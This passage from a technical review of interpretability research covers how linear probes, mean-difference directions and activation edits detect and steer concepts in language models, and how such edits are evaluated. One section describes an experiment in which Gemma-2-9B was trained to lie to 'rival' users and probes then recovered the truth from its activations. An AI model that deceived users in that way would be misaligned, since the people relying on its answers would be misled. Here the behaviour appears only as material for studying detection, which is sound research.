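
The attacks change the intended concept but badly damage the other one. But they were still the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them must arise because AlterRep sets a value and INLP erases one. Canby and colleagues argue that erasing a value is less meaningful than setting one. Swapping "boy" for "boys" gives a sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were not trained on anything like an erased activation.

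The scoring rule may also penalise successful erasure. It requires the validation probe to assign 50% each to singular and plural, but about 70% of the subjects in the data are singular, so a probe that found no information about number might reasonably assign 70% to singular. A flawless erasure would then score only 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. INLP and RLACE scored about half that, so this effect could explain only part of their shortfall.

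### Using the model's output layer as the probe

A probe trained on labels may draw its boundary in a different place from the model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building the edit without a probe. Its method, HDMI, uses the model's own logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next word. To make a singular subject plural, HDMI changes the activation to increase the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

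They ran their experiments at the last layer, where each logit is a linear function of the activation. If the output weights for the two words are w₁ (for "are") and w₂ (for "is"), the gradient of the logit difference is d = w₁ − w₂ at every activation. Thirty steps of size 1, the setting they report, change an activation h to h + 30d. This is ordinary steering along a linear probe, except that the probe comes from the model's own output weights.

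When the edit raised only the new word's logit, without also subtracting the old word's, completeness on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity was almost unchanged at 0.81. The weights for "is" and "are" may point in similar directions, so an edit that raises one can raise the other too.

They compared HDMI with three of the earlier methods on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using the same Wikipedia sentences as Canby and colleagues. The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order.

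| Method | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

(The PGD figures for Pythia are from the main results. The appendix repeats the Llama figures in their place, probably by mistake.)

HDMI also did well on most of the paper's other tasks, which come from CausalGym, a collection of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical property. But on one of the Llama tasks, which tests how the model links a word to a gap later in the sentence, HDMI scored 0.63 for reliability and FGSM scored 0.96.

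Some of these comparisons are less informative than they look. The probes behind the rival methods were at first only about 70% accurate on some Pythia tasks, which made those methods unstable. Khorasani and colleagues raised the accuracy by training the probes on more of the data, but weak probes may still explain some of the low scores. For the CausalGym tasks, the "other" property was the type of preposition near the verb, but one task uses prompts such as "John walked because", which contain no preposition. All four methods scored exactly 1 for selectivity on that task, perhaps because all of the validation probe's training examples had the same answer.

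A larger problem is that HDMI changes the output by construction. Adding 30d raises the difference between the two logits by 30‖d‖² whatever the model normally does, just as steering along a probe always changes that probe's output. The only evidence therefore comes from the validation probes, and it is hard to interpret at the last layer. In grammatical text the verb always agrees with the subject in number, so a probe trained to detect a plural subject could succeed by picking up that the model is about to write "are". HDMI might change the upcoming verb without changing anything the model has stored about the subject, and still score well for completeness. The same doubt applies to Canby's last-layer results. Editing an earlier layer would help, because the model would then have to use the subject's number to produce the verb itself.

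### Errors that probes share

A validation probe is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the probe that guided the edit, and training it on different sentences does not ensure this. In the earlier example with activations (s + n, n), a second probe trained on fresh examples would learn the same weights as the first, because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise in every sample. It would score the edited activation (0, 1) as fully unfavourable, giving a completeness of 1. A probe for n would have revealed the problem, but researchers train probes only for properties they have thought to label.

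The same thing happens with images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers trained on separate samples tend to learn the same fragile but predictive patterns because those patterns are properties of the data. This would explain why an attack on one classifier often fools another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two classifiers use separate halves of the input features. An attack on one would not transfer to the other, but an attack on a classifier that uses every feature should still fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained in fundamentally different ways, such as one that learns from labels and one that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

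These results suggest that the second probe should be a different type from the first. In the two-entry example, a classifier based on the mean difference uses only the first entry, which is 0 after the edit. It would assign 50% each to favourable and unfavourable, so completeness would be 0.5 instead of 1.

Canby and colleagues compared linear and non-linear validation probes. The methods ranked in the same order at each layer with both types, but their scores differed. INLP and RLACE, which remove only linear information, scored higher on completeness with linear probes, apparently because non-linear probes could still detect some of the remaining information. Completeness is overestimated when the validation probe misses the same information as the probe used to build the edit.

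An edit's score can change even when one judge is replaced by another of the same kind. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed the oracle score twice for the same set of edited handwritten digits, training new classifiers for a different scaling of the pixel values. The score fell from 73% to 48% for edits made with Wachter's method, which closely resembled adversarial examples. It barely changed, from 93% to 92%, for edits made with a method based on a generative model.

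Scoring an edit with several classifiers is therefore better than using one. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) scored its edited X-rays with six independently trained classifiers and got the same ranking of methods from each. Once a method has been optimised for a score, that score is no longer an independent test of it. The same paper found that one rival method did much worse without a training stage guided by a measure of the edits' effectiveness.

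Correlated concepts also cause shared errors. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a classifier will rarely ignore a feature correlated with its target. Canby and colleagues guard against this by choosing training sentences in which the grammatical number of the subject is unrelated to that of the distracting noun. This protects against that correlation, but not against any they did not label. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) turns the edited activation back into text, where a reader might notice a change that nobody probed for.

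Steering research often relies on such judges. *Curveball Steering* (2026) scores steered activations at the last layer with a linear classifier, alongside other measures. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) steers by following one classifier's gradient and scores the result with another at the last layer. The paper checked the second classifier on the 15 comparisons where its scores for two steering methods differed most, using a language model to judge the generated text. The language model agreed with the classifier in 10 cases. Coin flips would agree at least that often about 15% of the time, so this is weak support for the classifier.

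### A perfect score for a concept the model ignores

Even if the validation probes are perfectly accurate, they measure only the activation, not what later layers do with it. In the two-entry example, the mean shift from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) scores 1 for both completeness and selectivity, because any sensible probe for s gives the new reading and a probe for n gives the same reading as before. The scores are the same whether the model uses the sign of the first entry, in which case its output flips, or only the ReLU unit, in which case its output stays the same. Real models may also fail to respond to an edit. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a model in which a probe was at least 99.9% accurate but edits had no spatially selective effect.

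An edit with a low score may also work through a real mechanism. The edit to (0, 1) scores only 0.5 for completeness with the mean-difference classifier, but if the model subtracts the second entry from the first, the edit changes the output through the model's normal computation.

The scores are most useful for interpreting a null result. If an edit does not change the output but several different validation probes detect a change in the concept, the model probably does not use the concept in the form those probes read at that site. If only some do, the edit may have missed the copy that the model uses, as happened with the question-answering BERT.

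When the output does change, selectivity is the score to check. Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits generally made BERT choose the wrong verb form more often, compared with 98.6% accuracy before any edit. AlterRep, the most reliable method in that layer, made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time at most of the strengths tested. But FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack had their largest effects at strengths above their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had fallen further. If a researcher had chosen the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, the edit would also have disturbed BERT's representation of the distracting noun's number, so the researcher could not have attributed the whole effect to the subject's number.

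## The direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it

A probe can detect a concept almost perfectly and still be a poor direction to steer along. In the two-entry example, one entry held only noise, and the probe used it to cancel the noise in the other. Steering along the probe's weights therefore changed both entries. The same can happen with any linear probe when the entries of an activation vary together.

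### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain carries out a task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned that a surgeon relying on such a map might cut in the wrong place. They describe one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal magnitude although only one records the brain signal. The activations h = (s + n, n) have the same structure, with noise n in place of the heartbeat. In another of their examples, a sensor whose average reading is the same in both conditions gets twice the weight of the sensor that responds to the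 task.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights w a filter, because they extract a score ŝ = w·h from the data. The matching pattern a shows how the data change when the score changes. To find it, measure h from its average and write

h = aŝ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(h, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = w·h, the left side equals Σ_h w, where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations. So

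a = Σ_h w / Var(ŝ),

and the pattern points along Σ_h w. It has the same direction as the filter if, for example, the entries of h are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rare in real data.

In the two-entry example, s has variance 1 and n has variance 0.01. The first entry of h therefore has variance 1.01, the second has variance 0.01, and their covariance is 0.01. With the probe's weights w = (1, −1),

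Σ_h w = (1.01 − 0.01, 0.01 − 0.01) = (1, 0).

The probe reads both entries, but only the first one changes with the concept.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 sensors with a known signal. The patterns they recovered correlated with the signal's true layout at 0.96 to 0.99, while the filters correlated with it at 0.44. Penalising large weights, a common way to keep a classifier simple, raised the filters' correlation to 0.65 and 0.76.

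### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

For one standard probe, the pattern is exactly the mean difference. Write Δμ for the mean difference and Σ_W for the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary among texts with the same label. The Fisher discriminant is

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ.

The linear discriminant is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ_W is the covariance within classes. Of all linear scores, it gives the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. Multiplying by Σ_W⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. If activations within each class vary equally in every direction, the discriminant points the same way as Δμ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic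 regression with enough data finds the same direction.

The proof takes two lines. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes. If a share π of the texts have the concept, then Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h w = Δμ + π(1 − π)(Δμ·w)Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)Δμ·w]Δμ.

The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern points along Δμ. The discriminant is therefore the better direction for reading the concept, while the mean difference is the direction in which activations with and without the concept differ. This suggests that the mean difference will steer better but doesn't prove it, because neither formula accounts for what later layers do with the activation.

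### Comparing two directions

Two studies of truthfulness, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) and *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite both as finding that the mean difference can steer better than the probe.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). The mean difference and a trained linear probe performed almost equally, averaging 0.942 and 0.940. For steering, they had a language model grade whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined the three grades into a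 score from 0 to 2. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, both well below the 0.894 achieved by simply prompting the model.

Better detection didn't bring better steering for sparse autoencoders either. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the features' existing labels, average AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A single direction can still both detect and steer fairly well. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both and scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering.

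Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, steered four language models towards simple topics such as coffee and chess. The logit lens, which reads an activation through the model's own output weights, generally worked better than probes. To edit an activation, they changed its logit lens readings and mapped them back with an approximate inverse of the output weights. This method therefore also uses one set of vectors to read and another to write. They suspect that probes and steering vectors did worse because both had learned spurious correlations.

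### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

A comparison of two directions can't show whether something between them would work better, and one direction may win only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems. They used a family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ swamps the covariance and leaves the mean difference. A small λ gives something close to the Fisher discriminant when Σ_W has an inverse. In their experiments it has none, because they had fewer texts than the activation has entries. The small-λ end is then the part of Δμ at a right angle to all the within-class variation they observed.

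The unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-entry example, τ is 0.01 and all the within-class variation lies along (1, 1). The family's direction approaches the probe's weights, (1, −1), as λ approaches zero. It is (2, −1) at λ = τ and (11, −1) at λ = 10τ, and it approaches the mean difference, (1, 0), as λ grows.

They tested 14 members of this family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just before the midpoint of each model. For truthfulness, the probe was applied to questions paired with true or false answers, and the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe was applied to Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of a positive rather than a negative word after "Overall, the experience was".

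To compare directions fairly, they measured each one's side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence they computed the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities without and with steering, which is zero if steering changes nothing, and averaged the results. They then set each direction's strength so that all had the same small average, and compared them at those strengths. This prevents a direction from scoring better just because it was applied at a strength that changes neutral text more, though directions that change neutral text equally may still differ in how much they disturb the model on the task.

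For both concepts in all three models, the probes detected the concept best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

Much of this weakness arises because the directions are poorly aligned with the mean difference, Δμ. At λ = τ, their cosine similarities with Δμ were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that the model responds only to the part of the push that lies along Δμ. Across the family, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. They were often too low for Gemma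 and for sentiment, so other parts of the push must sometimes matter.

The mismatch was reversed in Gemma, where the mean difference was a poor probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering along it changed the model's behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six members of the family. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference barely affected truthfulness. But in four of the 59 cases, the range of steering directions statistically indistinguishable from the best overlapped with the corresponding range of probes, so one direction might have served both purposes.

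### A gain that depends on the texts

For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered most strongly with a direction between the probe and the mean difference, but its advantage depended at least partly on the text used to build the directions. They chose this direction on half of their test data and measured it on the other half, where it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. The probe was built from up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they built the directions from the steering prompts instead, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

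The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. "Matched" means the probe and the steering used the same text format.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original | λ = τ, matched | Chosen direction, original | Chosen direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
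| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The matched values for truthfulness in Gemma are large mostly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by about two thirds. In all six matched comparisons, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

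The gain also depends on the layer and the type of edit. At some other layers, an intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference for truthfulness. The same happened in Llama and Qwen when the researchers rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding to it, although their version of rotation let intermediate directions push harder on the task. So the evidence that probing and steering favour different directions is much stronger than the evidence for any particular best steering direction.

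### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Probes and steering vectors also need different formulas when researchers transfer them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map on neutral text that predicts model B's activation from model A's, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, and a separate map in the other direction, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Moving h_A by δ moves the predicted h_B by Mδ, so a steering vector δ becomes Mδ. But a probe scores activations, and

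w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c,

so a probe w becomes Nᵀw.

The choice of formula mattered a lot. Gemma's mean difference had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other two models' own mean differences when it was transferred to them as a steering vector, but between −13% and 7% when it was transferred with the probe formula.

With the right formulas, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. Probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons. This might mean that the directions that detect a concept are more similar across models than the directions that change it, but the evidence is tentative. AUROC can't rise above 1, which compresses differences between good probes. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept only 65% to 79%, and they kept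 the larger share in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The 12 comparisons involve only three models, so they are not independent.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to unify the direction that detects a concept and the direction that changes it at the model's output. The score for each possible next word there is h·u, where h is the final activation and u is that word's output vector. As in HDMI, the difference between two output vectors works as a probe. For gender, this direction r could be the output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king".

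A good steering vector t for gender should not change unrelated concepts. Suppose the direction r' detects whether the output is in English or French. Adding t to h changes the reading along r' by r'·t, so r'·t should be zero. Steering with t = r often fails this test because r' and r need not be perpendicular.

Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with an inner product under which the reading directions of concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They propose rᵀC⁻¹r', where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector is then t = C⁻¹r, which changes the language reading by r'·C⁻¹r. This change is zero if C is the right choice.

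*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change of coordinates. Multiplying the output vectors by an invertible matrix A and the activations by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves every h·u unchanged. With A = C^(−1/2), r and t both become C^(−1/2)r, so in these coordinates the same vector detects the concept and changes it.

Haufe's formula also multiplies a reading direction by a matrix to get another direction, but the result can differ from Park's. Haufe's matrix is the covariance of the activations and describes which changes occur together in the data. Park's matrix comes from the output weights and describes how the model converts the final activation into words. Park's is closer to what a steering experiment needs, but the argument applies only to the last layer, where the word scores are linear in the activation. After an edit at a middle layer,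 like those of Sadeghi and Becker, the remaining layers can respond non-linearly.

The evidence for the right angles is also disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques both this paper and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies, found that the reported geometry appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Right angles are therefore weak evidence that C has separated the concepts correctly.

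### What a failure or a success shows

If steering along a probe's weights has little effect, the model may still rely on the concept. A researcher who tested truthfulness in Llama only at λ = τ would have found about a fifth of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

Ablation along the weights can be even more misleading. In the two-entry example the probe's score is exactly s, so removing the direction (1, −1) from h = (s + n, n) leaves

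(s + n, n) − (s/2)(1, −1) = (s/2 + n, s/2 + n).

The original probe now outputs zero for every text, but both entries contain the concept, even the second, which did not before. A model that uses the sign of the first entry would give nearly the same answers as before, although it depends entirely on the concept. Removing the mean-difference direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which does not contain the concept. Elazar and colleagues used repeated removals on BERT to guard against the concept surviving the removal of a single probe's direction.

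Success along the mean difference has a different weakness, because Δμ includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. Suppose the activation has a third entry that records a review's length, and favourable reviews tend to be longer. The activation might be (s + n, n, 0.6s + m), where m is the variation in length unrelated to sentiment. The mean difference is (2, 0, 1.2), so steering along it also increases the recorded length. If the model's output depends only on length, steering will still change it. The probe (1, −1, 0) ignores length and recovers the sentiment perfectly, so it is more selective in this respect. Its pattern, Σ_h w = (1, 0, 0.6), also includes length. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't separate processes that occur together.

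Sadeghi and Becker had this difficulty with a third concept, "unknown". They asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowed it to reply "I don't know", and collected six answers per question. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct, and took the mean difference between these questions and the rest. On questions where the models had previously given a wrong answer that they seldom repeated, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate at which they declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 to 9 points. But the models had already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the "unknown" questions, so the direction may represent missing knowledge, a readiness to say "I don't know", or both. The researchers did not test a direction built only from questions the models had answered wrongly, which would have helped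 to separate these possibilities.

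## Whether the rest of the model responds to the edit

A direction that works for a concept in general can still have no effect in a particular sentence, because the effect of an edit depends on the later layers. Those layers may be insensitive to the direction, or they may respond by changing words unrelated to the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits the effect of a small edit into three factors, and the edit can fail if any one of them is low.

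### The effect of a small push

The softmax function turns a model's logits z into its probabilities p for the next word. To measure a concept c in the output, Shafran and Geva make a list r_c with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. For refusal, "cannot" and "won't" would get a 1. The total probability of the concept's words is then r_c·p, and the aim is to find how much adding v to the activation h changes it.

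The calculation needs the Jacobian J, which is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of h changes. For a small push v, the logits change by about u = Jv. Since probabilities must add up to 1, a word becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. If ū is that average, weighted by the words' current probabilities, then word i changes by

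Δp_i ≈ p_i(u_i − ū).

Adding this up over the concept's words gives the covariance between r_c and u, in which each word counts in proportion to its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

r_c·Δp ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r_c) × Corr_p(r_c, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call these factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity, σ_p(Jv), measures how unevenly the push changes the logits. If every logit rises by the same amount, capacity is zero and the probabilities do not change.

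Responsiveness, σ_p(r_c), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It does not depend on the push. It is largest when q is one half and close to zero when the concept's words are almost impossible or almost certain.

Alignment, Corr_p(r_c, Jv), lies between −1 and 1 and measures whether the push raises the probability of the concept's words in particular. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

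Suppose a push raises the logit of every word for the concept by 0.1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. If q is the total probability of the concept's words, the formula gives a change of 0.1q(1 − q). That is a gain of 0.025 if q starts at 0.5, but only about 0.0001 if it starts at 0.001. Capacity is also lower in the second case, because it weights each word by its probability. The factors are therefore not independent, and Shafran and Geva rarely found high capacity with low responsiveness.

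The formula uses slopes at the original activation, so it can miss what a larger push would do. In the two-entry example, the ReLU unit is off at the starting activation (1, 0). Its slope there is zero, so the formula predicts no effect through it, even though the smallest edit that flips the probe turns the unit on. The formula also predicts no effect for a model that uses the sign of h₁, because the sign stays constant until h₁ reaches zero.

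### Measuring the three factors

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", in a way that expressed the concept. It also completed each opening once in an ordinary way. A word counted as expressing a concept if it appeared in the concept's training sentences and never in the ordinary ones. The comparison used only 243 ordinary sentences, so each concept's word list probably includes many words that have little to do with it.

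When activations were pushed along random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, the capacity formula closely predicted the change in the output. A second test estimated how many directions the output is sensitive to, using a measure that would equal k if the output responded equally to k directions and not at all to the rest. The median ranged from 23 in Qwen to 47 in Llama, about 1% of the available dimensions. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also vary from one sentence to the next.

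With all directions set to the same length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe weights and 90% more than random directions. This may partly explain why Sadeghi and Becker steered more strongly with directions close to the mean difference.

As long as steering left the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in word probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random directions gave the same pattern, so this restriction seems to come from the sentence rather than the steering direction. In Llama's vocabulary, 2.5% is still about 3,200 tokens, so steering can make an unlikely word likely, but it rarely produces one that the context had made almost impossible.

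Alignment varied widely between sentences. For each sentence, Shafran and Geva computed the direction with the best alignment for a given concept. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two sentences had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. Different directions might still have had the same effect, so they also tried each sentence's best direction in other sentences. These directions kept less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between many contexts and will suit some much better than others.

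The position of the edit matters too. In one example, a model reads "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and a researcher steers towards "green". The last word has the highest capacity, but the alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". According to the formula, steering at "green" raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as steering at the last word.

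To see how the factors combine, they steered 16,000 passages of web text, each along the mean difference for a concept at one of the last eight positions. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The concept's words gained 84% less probability when only capacity was low than when all three factors were high, and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, steering towards a concept made its words less probable.

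Some of this follows from the algebra. The product of the factors is the effect of a small push, so a low factor reduces the effect and a negative correlation reverses it. The experiment also showed that the formula still works at the strengths they used, and that all three factors vary enough in ordinary text to determine whether the effect is strong or absent. When they steered at only a quarter of the positions, choosing those where the formula predicted the largest effect beat choosing at random in 19 of 20 comparisons, by 44% on average.

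### Causal probes

Since an ordinary linear probe can use directions that barely affect the output, Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes". For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average, over the current word and the next seven. They then trained a linear probe and, after every training step, removed any part of its weights outside those directions.

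They steered with each probe from 16 neutral openings, and a language model graded the outputs for fluency and for how clearly they expressed the concept. The median score was higher with causal probes than with ordinary probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Most of the gain came from clearer expression of the concept. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference.

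Ordinary probes put considerable weight on directions that help them detect a concept but have little effect on the output. If steering along an ordinary probe fails, it makes sense to try a causal probe next. But success with a causal probe is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it may appear, because its directions were chosen for their influence on the output. A direction that strongly affects the output may correlate with the concept in the training texts without being the one the model uses to process it. HDMI, which builds its edit from the model's output weights, has a similar weakness.

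### When steering does nothing

Steering can have no effect even when the model uses the information, although researchers often read a null result as a sign that it does not. The edit may be too small or at the wrong layer or position, the model may hold another copy of the information, or later layers may not use the chosen direction. The test may also be unable to show an effect.

A null result on hallucination, where models state falsehoods as facts, is hard to interpret for this last reason. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was wrong. They then computed the mean difference between the activations for wrong and right answers, using a compressed version of the activations, and added it at one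 layer just before the answer began. At all six strengths they tried, from −3 to +3 standard deviations of the activations, no wrong answer became right in any model.

The probes were weak, with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73 at best, so the direction may have captured little about hallucination. A single direction might also signal that a model is about to make a mistake, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a country's capital. The two smallest models answered only about one question in ten correctly, so the right answer often had very little probability before steering. In Shafran and Geva's terms, responsiveness was probably close to zero.

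The exact zero is also suspicious because Roy and colleagues got it again when they let the models choose words at random according to their probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model run this way should turn some of its wrong answers into right ones by luck, with or without steering. A fault in the edit or the scoring could explain the zero, and they describe no check that the edit changed the outputs at all. They accept that the direction might only correlate with hallucination or that the edit might be poorly calibrated. The result is therefore weak evidence about how these models come to hallucinate.

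### Dose, layer and position

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a more informative case. Each prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained to predict the true bit on prompts from both allies and rivals then perfectly separated new rival prompts by their true bit, with an AUROC of 1.000.

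Steering along this probe had almost no effect. None of the model's 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful at doses of up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length, and at most two did at doses of up to 1.35 times that length, in either direction. Jayabahu also tested a version of Gemma that had only been told to deceive rivals and that answered them truthfully about 21% of the time. That share stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% across an eightfold range of small doses.

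Steering this second version with larger doses had some effect, but steering along a different probe had much more. Jayabahu had trained this probe only on prompts from allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so it could have learned to detect either one. On rival prompts, it ranked the true bit almost exactly backwards. When Jayabahu steered at layer 32 on rival prompts where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only probe, but only from 37% to 52% with the probe that detected the truth perfectly.

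A natural explanation is that the ally-only probe partly reads the answer the model is about to give, which would make it poor at detecting the truth but effective at changing the output. The experiment does not establish this, because each push had the same sign on every trial and may have just favoured one answer over the other. Jayabahu points out that this could happen whether the direction represents the true bit or the answer.

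The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In layers 8 and 16, the two probes had almost the same direction and similar effects. In layer 24, steering along either probe completely determined the answer at doses of about 0.92 times the activation's length or more. In layer 40, two layers from the end, neither probe had much effect. A researcher who tried only layer 40, or only small doses, might have concluded that neither direction mattered to the model.

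A small dose can also fail to change the output even when the output depends entirely on the concept. In the two-entry example, if the model uses the sign of h₁, a push of −0.9 from (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged, while a push of −1.1 flips it. The gap between typical activations with and without the concept is a useful measure for the dose, because a dose that covers only a fraction of this gap may not take the activation past the point where the model's behaviour changes. Expressing the dose as a percentage of the activation's total length does not show how much of the gap it covers, since most of that length may have nothing to do with the concept. But a larger dose is also more likely to be off-distribution.

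An edit can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with a probe's weights at a single layer did not change a model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared after a few layers. The added vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers write something that cancels it, though it may matter less as the rest of the activation grows. *Stories in Space* attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change. When the steering was applied at a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

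Some of that improvement is automatic, since steering directly raises the probe's reading at every steered layer. Only readings after the last steered layer, or the model's behaviour, show whether the effect lasts. The experiment still suggests that a null result at one layer should lead to tests at others. The green box example shows the same for positions.

### Ignored directions and redundant causes

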